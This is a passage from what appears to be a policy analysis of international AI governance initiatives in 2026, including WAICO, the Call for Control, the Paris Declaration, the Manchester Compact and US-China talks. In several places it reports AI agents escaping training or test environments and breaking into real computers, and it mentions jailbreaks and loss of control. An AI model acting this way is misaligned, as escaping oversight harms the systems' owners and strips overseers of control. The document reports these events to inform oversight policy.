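In return, members may give China mainly diplomatic support. Basu expects Chinese officials to use WAICO to reach a preliminary consensus on AI and then coordinate positions at the UN. Members may also come to depend on Chinese models and cloud systems. Basu adds that a Chinese model might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever it runs.

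That last danger is easiest to reduce with open models, since a capable user can retrain them and host them domestically. Many of WAICO's members lack people who can do that. Teaching these skills well would make members less dependent on China, so they should ask for courses on testing and modifying models as well as on using Chinese products.

### No part in checking frontier AI

WAICO's three priorities do not include inspecting developers or testing frontier models. The founding agreement commits members to a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction for AI, but this aim does not give the Secretariat a way to check compliance. The American companies that build many of the leading models are outside WAICO's membership.

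On the international law site Völkerrechtsblog, a lawyer proposed a treaty body with the same name, inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise safety standards and monitor whether members comply. The members that signed in Shanghai instead chose a body for cooperation.

One reason may be what Chinese officials mean by safety. People close to the regulators told Graylin that officials mostly meant information security and content control. They paid much less attention to biological or chemical misuse, and the laboratories gave little priority to loss of control. The subject is not taboo, however. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Several people Graylin met also expressed support, unprompted, for an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to the nuclear agency's work and perhaps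 linked to the UN, but they did not present it as a task for WAICO.

WAICO could do some modest safety work without inspectors. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. WAICO's members will probably be heavy users of those models, and the Chinese government sits on the Council. Members could ask for a shared set of tests, published in several languages, that a model should pass before a ministry adopts it.

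### Why China wants the UN at the centre

China's case for WAICO begins with unequal access. In June, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's wish to close the digital divide, through "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". Chinese officials had complained that the Western-led summits neglected developing countries' priorities. At the UN, by contrast, every state has an equal vote in the General Assembly and does not need a host's invitation.

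The complaint is well founded, since 118 countries had no part in the seven earlier initiatives. It also suits China, because developing countries form a majority at the UN and many of them want the training and infrastructure China offers. Basu's view that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the organisation seems too strong, since Western states can still organise 57 votes against a text on AI.

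The UN also gives governments the leading role. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, notes that China prefers digital policy negotiated between states to the Internet Governance Forum, where companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside officials. Caster fears that respect for national sovereignty will in practice mean deference to state control of information. A democratic member could also cite sovereignty to refuse a Chinese system that censors its citizens, but the principle does not protect people whose own government censors them.

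If the UN is the main channel, China has to explain why it founded a separate organisation. It probably did so partly for speed. A group of willing states can start work without persuading all 193 UN members, and the United States cannot block it. As host, China also gains more influence over appointments and the agenda than any single state would have in a new UN agency.

António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech, he warned that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His presence gave WAICO prestige but did not make it part of the UN.

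### Who joined and who stayed away

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was among the most enthusiastic supporters and thought WAICO could become a leading institution for AI. Two months before the signing, Basu had written that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. The signatures have made that judgement out of date, but they don't contradict his view that these countries will avoid adopting China's whole outlook. Kenya, for example, also belongs to the network of safety institutes that Western governments lead. Thailand's prime minister attended the conference, but Thailand was not among the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July.

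India sent officials but was the only original BRICS country not to join. India's World attributes this to strained relations with China and concern about Chinese influence over critical technology. Indian start-ups nevertheless use Chinese open models to save money, and some switch to them after building a first version on an American model. Staying out of WAICO therefore does little to reduce India's dependence on Chinese AI. The Indian government set aside 20 billion rupees for AI in the year to March 2026 and spent 3.79 billion.

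The United States also stayed out. Its AI Action Plan had already treated international bodies mainly as places to counter Chinese influence, while American officials urged other countries to buy American chips and models. That offer looked less dependable after the Commerce Department briefly restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Blablová thinks such sudden changes could make China seem the steadier partner.

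No EU government had signed by the end of July either. Caster called Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe, because WAICO competes with the EU's effort to base AI rules on human rights. Blablová thought it was a mistake to start by treating WAICO as a rule-making body, and expected Chinese norms to spread more through products than through documents. Her account better fits the first few months, when China announced courses and centres but WAICO produced no rules that bind its members. Some Western support came from the scientific journal Nature. A 2025 editorial in the journal, excerpted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025), urged governments to join and argued that such a body was in every country's interest.

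### WAICO and the UN's forums

WAICO overlaps most with the UN's plans for capacity-building. More than 20 UN members have nominated centres for a UN-backed training network, and the proposed Global Fund for AI has similar aims. Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to be a rival that sets standards and creates dependence before the UN agrees on anything, but that in its actual work WAICO is more of a partner, whose programmes could connect with the fund. He advises Western governments to seek observer status.

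WAICO has done too little to compete with the UN. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026) reported that China's economic planning agency and Foreign Ministry met the signatories the day after the signing to discuss governance, industrial cooperation and how to set up the organisation. Four months later WAICO was still not fully running. It has no scientific panel like the UN's, and with 38 members it cannot replace the Global Dialogue, which drew 163 delegations. For now it complements the UN's work, because the Global Fund does not yet exist and a poor country loses little by accepting a training place from China.

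That could change in May 2027, when governments meet in New York to agree on common understandings about AI. WAICO's members make up about a fifth of the UN's member states. If they arrive with a position drafted by China, WAICO will have become a voting bloc. If they ask for WAICO's courses to be included in the UN's training network, and for independent tests of the models those courses use, WAICO will be much closer to the service China advertised.

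## Joint calls and compacts by groups of states

China founded WAICO with 28 other signatories instead of waiting for the whole UN. Other governments have also gone ahead without the whole UN, but by issuing joint texts rather than creating an organisation. One or two leaders draft a short text, phone colleagues who are likely to agree, publish it with the first signatures and invite everyone else to sign. No parliament has to ratify the text, so it can be ready within weeks, and no opponent can block it. Governments that join later usually have to accept the existing wording, and any signatory can ignore the text without breaking a law.

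The G7 used this method for advanced AI in 2023. Three more initiatives followed within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026: a call begun by Norway and Finland, a declaration hosted by France, and a compact proposed by Britain.

### The Hiroshima Process

The G7's leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, and told their ministers to work out a common approach to generative AI. By 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies. The code asks developers to test their models for risks before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect model weights from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content.

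Other countries could join the Hiroshima AI Process only after the G7 had finished writing the guiding principles and code of conduct. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for governments that supported the process, starting with 49 countries and regions.

The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. A company answers a standard questionnaire on subjects such as how it looks for risks, secures its models and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese firms.

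The scheme made companies easier to compare, because readers could see how two developers answered the same question about testing for dangerous abilities instead of searching through blog posts and technical papers. But the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, and a company loses nothing by giving a vague answer or not taking part. The code's main achievement was a common vocabulary that drafters of later texts could use. It also had American support, which none of the 2026 initiatives has had so far.

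### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, began contacting other leaders about AI after warnings from inside the industry. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published on 16 September, he says that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Five days later he and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published the Call, which cites the recent cases of AI systems breaking into real computers. It makes three demands:

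1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. **UN member states** should start from the mechanisms they already have and "explore creating an international institution". It would write standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

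The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing before release, but a company can't make a test compulsory for its competitors. Only governments can do that, and the Call does not ask them to pass such a law. Such testing would also have missed part of the problem that prompted the Call, because OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing. A developer may need outside scrutiny well before it has a product to release.

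The proposed institution is the most ambitious part of the Call. Suppose governments set a capability threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The institution would first define the test, including how strong the defences must be and how much time the model gets. It would then need to confirm a developer's results, perhaps by having outside evaluators repeat the test. If a model reached the threshold, the institution would call governments together to decide what to do.

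A threshold of this kind would not weaken as developers learned to train models with less computation. But it would require someone to test each promising model early enough for the meeting to be useful. The Call also gives the institution no power to stop a model. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, carried a news agency's summary saying the institution would summon states that cross the limits, which makes it sound like a court. Under the Call, a model's capabilities trigger a meeting, whether or not any state has misbehaved.

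A commitment to "explore" is weak. A government could meet it by sending an official to a seminar, and the leaders set no deadline. They probably needed weak wording to attract such a varied group, since a state that would refuse to admit inspectors can still agree to study the idea.

Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the list published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They came from:

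- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

Some reports the next day counted 21 countries, probably because both Finland's president and its prime minister had signed. The Call remained open to other leaders, and in November participants in the Barbados summit urged support for it.

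Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had also signed WAICO's founding agreement that summer. They evidently saw no contradiction between joining a Chinese-led organisation for cooperation and asking for international checks on frontier AI. China did not sign the Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, also lists the United States, Britain, France, Japan and India among the states that did not sign. Britain and France were each preparing their own initiative, which may be why they stayed out.

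A presenter asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call changes. He partly accepted the doubt implied by the question, but said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the most advanced research. Stubb said the options were to compete, cooperate or slow development, and he preferred cooperation.

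### The Paris Declaration

Emmanuel Macron brought companies into the next agreement. On 9 November 2026, he hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace, many of whom joined by video. They produced a text that the French presidency calls the Paris Call and the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration.

The list of signatories changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, names nine of each:

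- **Governments:** Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explains why. By the Barbados summit two weeks later, the number of national leaders had doubled.

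The signatories' main commitments were to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, use a standard format to publish results that are safe to share, and put testing tools in a public repository. The framework would give particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. These commitments could make results from different safety institutes easier to compare.

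On accountability, developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have a way of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". That goes further than the Call and fits the July incidents better. If a company sees its agents leaving a test environment, it should be able to cut them off from its own computers within minutes. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open models on other people's machines. The signatories acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards from such models, but set no rule about it.

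Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across a border. Mia Mottley's example of a foreign laboratory's agent attacking a Barbadian bank is such a case. The bank would still need a court that could hear its claim and make the laboratory pay, and the Declaration does not provide one.

The last commitment concerns warnings. Companies and governments would agree on how to classify incidents and share news of serious ones quickly, and governments would give whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers. The signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", but did not create an alert service. Their wording is even more cautious than that of the Call, whose signatories wanted to explore creating an institution.

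The Declaration also promises less on verification than its opening suggests. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as matters needing immediate results, and the version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. Yet developers promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already chooses its own evaluators and limits what they see could sign this without changing its practices.

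The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join the agreement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussion but did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement was too weak. The complaint is fair, because the signatories set no shared limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. They promised to comply strictly with standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but that helps only where an authority has good standards and enforces them.

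### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, wants an agreement that includes the countries missing from Paris. In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. He raised the plan in September, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he gave a parliamentary committee more detail and proposed a "Manchester Compact".

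The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

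Burnham's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that this had come much closer in recent months. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was highly uncertain. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

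The four aims do not cover what a developer should do if it reaches that point. If independent experts found that a company couldn't control a system that was improving itself, nothing in Burnham's outline would require the company to pause. The negotiators could add such a rule, but it would be much harder to agree on than transparency.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this month. Britain would then seek agreement on the compact before or at its own leaders' summit in November 2027. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act, and offered other governments the institute's help in the meantime. This help may prove more useful than the compact in the short run, since governments without their own testers could start learning from British ones straight away.

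On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers also agreed to look for ways their initiatives could support each other, and to share methods for testing AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) specifies that the agreement creates no legal rights or obligations.

G20 members normally work by consensus, so the countries whose participation matters most to the compact could also block it or remove its substance. The United States planned to press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Burnham's four aims don't require a new body, because existing national institutes could supply the independent experts. This makes his plan easier for Washington to accept than the Call's proposed institution. The other members could also go ahead without the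 United States, as most of them did in Johannesburg in 2025, when they issued a declaration despite the American boycott of the summit. Enikos, recounting Politico's reporting in the Greek article *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" and expects internal disagreements and a tight schedule to make agreement very difficult.

Britain has two weaknesses as a broker. Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) reports that Burnham used his first UN speech to announce both his G20 plan and an AI defence partnership with the United States. Chinese officials may doubt the neutrality of a country that is developing military AI with their main rival. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham also wants an international agreement before a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure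 from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. A common standard would spare companies from following many different rules, but if the G20 talks stall, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law. It would also have a better case abroad if it had already tried its proposals on developers at home.

### The four texts compared

| | Legal force | Verification | Deadline | Signatories |
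|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Voluntary | Companies report on themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers unchecked | None | Agreed by the G7; 20 organisations in the first reporting round |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Political appeal | A possible institution would "enable" it | None | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Political pledge | Independent evaluation "as appropriate" | None | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list |
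| Manchester Compact (proposed November 2026) | Undecided | Independent experts would check how developers manage risks | G20 summit, November 2027 | None yet |

### The case for middle powers

Most of these governments are middle powers, states with enough money or influence to help shape international rules but not to impose them. Supporters of the strategy can point out that Støre and Stubb had their Call ready within days of Støre's round of contacts, while UN members spent most of 2025 negotiating the terms of a panel and an annual meeting.

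Middle powers have started larger agreements this way. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. In December 1997, 122 states signed it, without the United States, Russia or China. Axworthy gave his coalition a date and a binding agreement to work towards, both of which the Call and the Paris Declaration lack. But Finland, Estonia and Latvia, all among the Call's first signatories, have since withdrawn from the mine treaty because they fear Russia. States may drop a limit on AI just as readily if they come to see a rival's systems as a threat.

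The Paris Declaration is better evidence that middle powers can influence AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it although their own government did not. The promises were mild, but the companies apparently wanted to stay on good terms with these governments, which are also large customers.

Some middle powers have stronger influence through the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply much of the specialised equipment and material. The Netherlands and Japan have used this position to restrict exports to China, largely at Washington's request. Using it against American companies would be far riskier, because ASML depends on American parts and the United States could retaliate. None of the three 2026 initiatives mentions chips.

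### The case that they bind nobody who matters

The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questions whether rules for frontier AI can be truly effective without the United States and China. Those two countries have most of the computing power needed to train such models. A promise by Finland or Kenya to control frontier models has little direct effect if nobody is training one there. The texts don't legally bind the states that signed them, and companies can reinterpret pledges they find inconvenient, as the Seoul commitments showed.

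The objection is strongest against the Call, which no company signed and which leaves others to explore the institution it proposes. It is somewhat weaker against the Paris Declaration, because two of the leading developers signed it. It would not apply to a Manchester Compact that all G20 members accepted, but Burnham might have to give up most of what he wants in the compact to get their agreement.

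A coalition can make up for the absence of the great powers where it controls access to its own markets. The first signatories of the Call and the Dutch list of Paris signatories total 24 countries, including every G7 member except Italy and the United States, and Italy belongs to the EU. A developer could do without Iceland's market, but hardly without the combined markets of Germany, Japan, Britain, France and Canada.

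Incident reporting is the most promising use of that influence, because it appears in all three of the 2026 initiatives and doesn't require inspectors to enter an American or Chinese laboratory. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models on its market to report serious incidents. The other governments could make the same duty, with the same definitions, a condition of selling in their countries, and agree to share the reports with one another. The duty would have to cover failures during training and internal use. Otherwise, a company could stay silent about an escape like the one in July until it had a product to sell. Some companies might still hide an incident, but doing so would break the law in two dozen countries.

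## Why the United States opposes global governance of AI

The United States signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration, and it has asked the G20 not to address AI. American companies make most of the world's leading models, so this refusal limits what any other government can achieve. The refusal is also fairly new, since the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024.

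### From sponsor to opponent

Donald Trump's first administration resisted the Canadian and French plan for a panel but eventually joined the Global Partnership on AI. Joe Biden's administration introduced a UN resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored and the General Assembly adopted without a vote. The resolution encouraged governments to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" and to help poorer countries use it, but it created no legal duties and left out military AI.

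That December Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. According to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, he praised the use of AI in drug discovery and warned that repressive governments were using it to watch journalists. In his speech *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the United States for its "international leadership" in governing AI.

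Nine months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records the speech. The Lexington Institute's sympathetic commentary, *Kratsios On AI*, took the speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy.

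The Biden administration had not proposed a world regulator either, so the two administrations differ less over binding rules than over voluntary ones. Biden's officials thought an unenforceable resolution might still influence how countries used AI, while Trump's officials see such resolutions as a first step towards international control.

### Two meetings of the Security Council

The Council first discussed AI in July 2023, when Britain held the presidency and wanted to introduce the subject. By its meeting of 23 September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into real computers, and members had to say what they would do about it.

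| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Britain | France |
| Outside experts | Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi | Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face |
| United States | Wanted countries to work together on shared principles | Rejected any new global structure |
| China | Wanted the UN to coordinate, and warned that AI could become a "runaway horse" | Wanted shared governance and public oversight of companies |
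| Russia | Doubted that enough was known to treat AI as a threat to peace | Wanted each state to decide on its own controls |
| Britain | Was preparing the Bletchley summit | Planned to seek global standards through the G20 |

*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) describes the September meeting as the Council's second on AI, but the Council also met on AI in 2024 and 2025. The September meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, as the Center on International Cooperation points out. Zhang expected two Chinese developers to speak, but Xinhua's Chinese-language report names only Bengio and the three company heads, so probably no Chinese laboratory addressed the Council.

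The Security Council deals with threats to international peace, and France had to show that frontier AI was one. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which some will use to do harm. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. France had already supported a statement on AI and peace in December 2025 with Slovenia, Denmark and Greece, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Liberia also thought AI belonged on the Council's agenda, though its ambassador warned against both too much and too little regulation.

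Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, instead concluded from the companies' warnings that governments could not leave it to the developers to prevent a disaster. He promised to seek a single set of global standards during Britain's G20 presidency.

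China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", as reported in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also wanted more open-source cooperation, which would suit China because its open models are already popular abroad.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said each state should choose its own controls. He wanted international talks to be inclusive, restricted to governments and run by consensus, which would let any participant, including Russia, block a text. Russia and the United States therefore agree that states should write their own rules, but Russia wants the UN to host the discussion. It joined WAICO, and it was apparently behind the text on AI that a General Assembly committee approved in November over American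 objections.

The September meeting was a briefing, so members made speeches and did not vote. The United States could have vetoed any binding text.

### The American argument and the replies

Many supporters of global governance openly want the drift that Kratsios warns about. The organisation Erdélyi and Goldsmith propose might gain legal powers later, and the agency Belfield proposes would start with shared tests and later add inspections. A government that opposes those later powers therefore has a reason to resist such bodies from the start.

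The record since 2018 gives the United States less cause for alarm. Negotiators weakened the Global Dialogue and the panel proposed by Canada and France, and international bodies for AI have so far lost powers much more often than they have gained them. A treaty also binds only the states that join it.

The sovereignty argument is that American voters can remove a government whose AI policy they dislike, but not a UN committee. A global regulator would spend most of its time on American companies, while other countries would hold nearly all the votes. This is a good argument against a world regulator, but it is weaker against Trager and colleagues' scheme, which leaves each company to its own national regulator, and weaker still against shared incident reports. Other countries have sovereignty too. Australians had no vote on how OpenAI ran its tests, but one of its agents got into the Australian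 government's health statistics.

Another reason for Washington to be cautious is that global rules could hinder innovation. When one country adopts a bad rule, others can compare results and avoid the mistake. A worldwide rule leaves no country to compare against and is harder to repeal. A treaty written in 2024 around a fixed compute threshold would already be out of date. But this is mainly a reason to write rules that governments can revise and to limit them to the riskiest systems. A common test before release might even save companies money if it replaced a dozen national ones. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic themselves asked the Council for common standards.

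American distrust of the UN also has some basis. China and Russia can veto action in the Security Council, and their allies help form majorities in the General Assembly. A government that censors its citizens could present this as AI safety. The UN Panel has also had trouble over donors, and the United States voted against the Panel's membership partly because of how the UN chose the members.

Distrust of the UN cannot explain the whole policy, because Kratsios's warning also covered other forums. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Washington made a similar request to the G20. If the UN's membership were the only problem, the United States could build something stronger with other democracies. Kratsios defended the Global Partnership on those grounds in 2020. Staying away from the UN's forums also gives the governments Washington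 distrusts more influence in them.

Competition with China is the hardest argument to answer. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If both countries agreed to limit training, American companies would find it hard to cheat, because employees talk to journalists and regulators can go to court. A Chinese laboratory might cheat unnoticed, since inspectors still have no reliable way to tell what a cluster has computed. If it did, the United States would lose its lead, which Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, calls the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

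The argument is strong against limits on training that nobody can verify, but it doesn't count against warning a rival about an accident, which gives away little. A larger lead over China also wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that their rivalry makes strong joint action very difficult. Better verification would make joint action easier, but Washington opposes new institutions everywhere, including the ones most likely to develop better verification.

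### The White House Accord and cooperation with allies

Six days after the Council meeting, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term, although the legal definition stayed the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

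The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Oddly, the AI auditors will be in place a month before the minimum standards. An accountant who audits a bank checks its books against rules the bank didn't write, but until the standards arrive, the AI auditors may have little to check a company against except its own policies. Even so, an outside auditor is an improvement on the Seoul promises, which let developers rely largely on their own tests.

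The accord has the usual limits of a voluntary scheme. For example, each company hires the auditor who will judge it. All six companies are American, so the accord does not cover models from China or France. It could help other countries if the auditors are good, because a safer American model is safer wherever it is used. But the Australian government, for example, would still depend on the US government or the company to tell it what an auditor had found.

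The administration prefers to work with allies by sharing products. Kratsios told the Council that he wanted "allies and partners" to share in the benefits of American technology. The United States also still compares testing methods with other governments through the network of safety institutes and has a defence partnership on AI with Britain. These arrangements let Washington choose its partners and change the terms at short notice, as it did with two Anthropic models in June.

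The United States is still willing to sign general principles. Both it and China accepted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

### The arrangement with China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes these talks as preparatory, with no concrete outcome. Official talks then stopped for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes this gap as remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks.

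The United States and China reached the main agreement in Washington on 24 September, the day after the Security Council met. The published text is a few sentences long. It establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and promises "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout.

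Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposed a dedicated channel for urgent AI incidents, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese power company found an intruder in its network and traced it to a computer in California, Chinese officials might suspect the American government. If the intruder was actually an AI agent that had escaped from a company's test, American officials could use the channel to explain this, identify the other machines involved and say who was shutting the agent down. China already has some domestic emergency arrangements that could connect to the channel, because its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

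Chinese officials would first have to believe the explanation, even though a real attacker could also claim to have had an accident. American officials would also have to know about the escape, and they couldn't warn China unless the company had told them. Australia learned of the intrusion into its own system only months later.

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from an American policy institute, lists four functions for a full arrangement. The September agreement covers about half of them:

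| Function | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared definitions of risks and incidents | The September text has none |
| Regular exchange of information | Dialogue agreed; Bessent expected it to cover testing before release |
| Procedures for notifying each other | Channel agreed, but staffing and alert thresholds not public |
| Consultation and review after an incident | Not in the September text |

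The third row relies on EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. This would be a workable starting point, but each side would still decide whether its own accident was serious enough to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety limits without explaining what they are. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should never start a major military action by itself, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The two countries remained rivals, and three days before the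 meeting the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### Compared with the nuclear understanding

Biden and Xi made an earlier promise about AI in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An army could keep this promise and still use AI to analyse radar data or warn of an attack, so some accounts go too far in describing it as a ban on AI in nuclear command.

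The Shenzhen understanding covers far more, because armies make many major decisions that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer. The leaders would have to agree on what makes an operation "major", and human involvement can mean much less than human control, as when an officer has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by AI.

Neither promise includes a way to verify it. This may matter less for nuclear weapons, since no leader has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war. But commanders in a conventional war have an interest in faster decisions, so they will be more tempted to interpret the Shenzhen promise loosely.

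The incident channel differs from both because it requires regular work. Officials have to answer messages, hold exercises and decide what to report, and each government will notice if the other stops replying. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese and US armed forces also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The memorandum could help if an AI incident looked like an attack.

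### Can a two-state deal lead to a wider one?

Kratsios wants the dialogue to stay small. After the September summit he wrote that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". From outside the administration, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also favours a modest exchange of technical practices. It would exclude export controls and open-source policy from the talks and send technical experts along with senior officials. This narrow agenda seems sensible for the first few meetings, which could easily collapse if either side tried to settle the chip dispute there.

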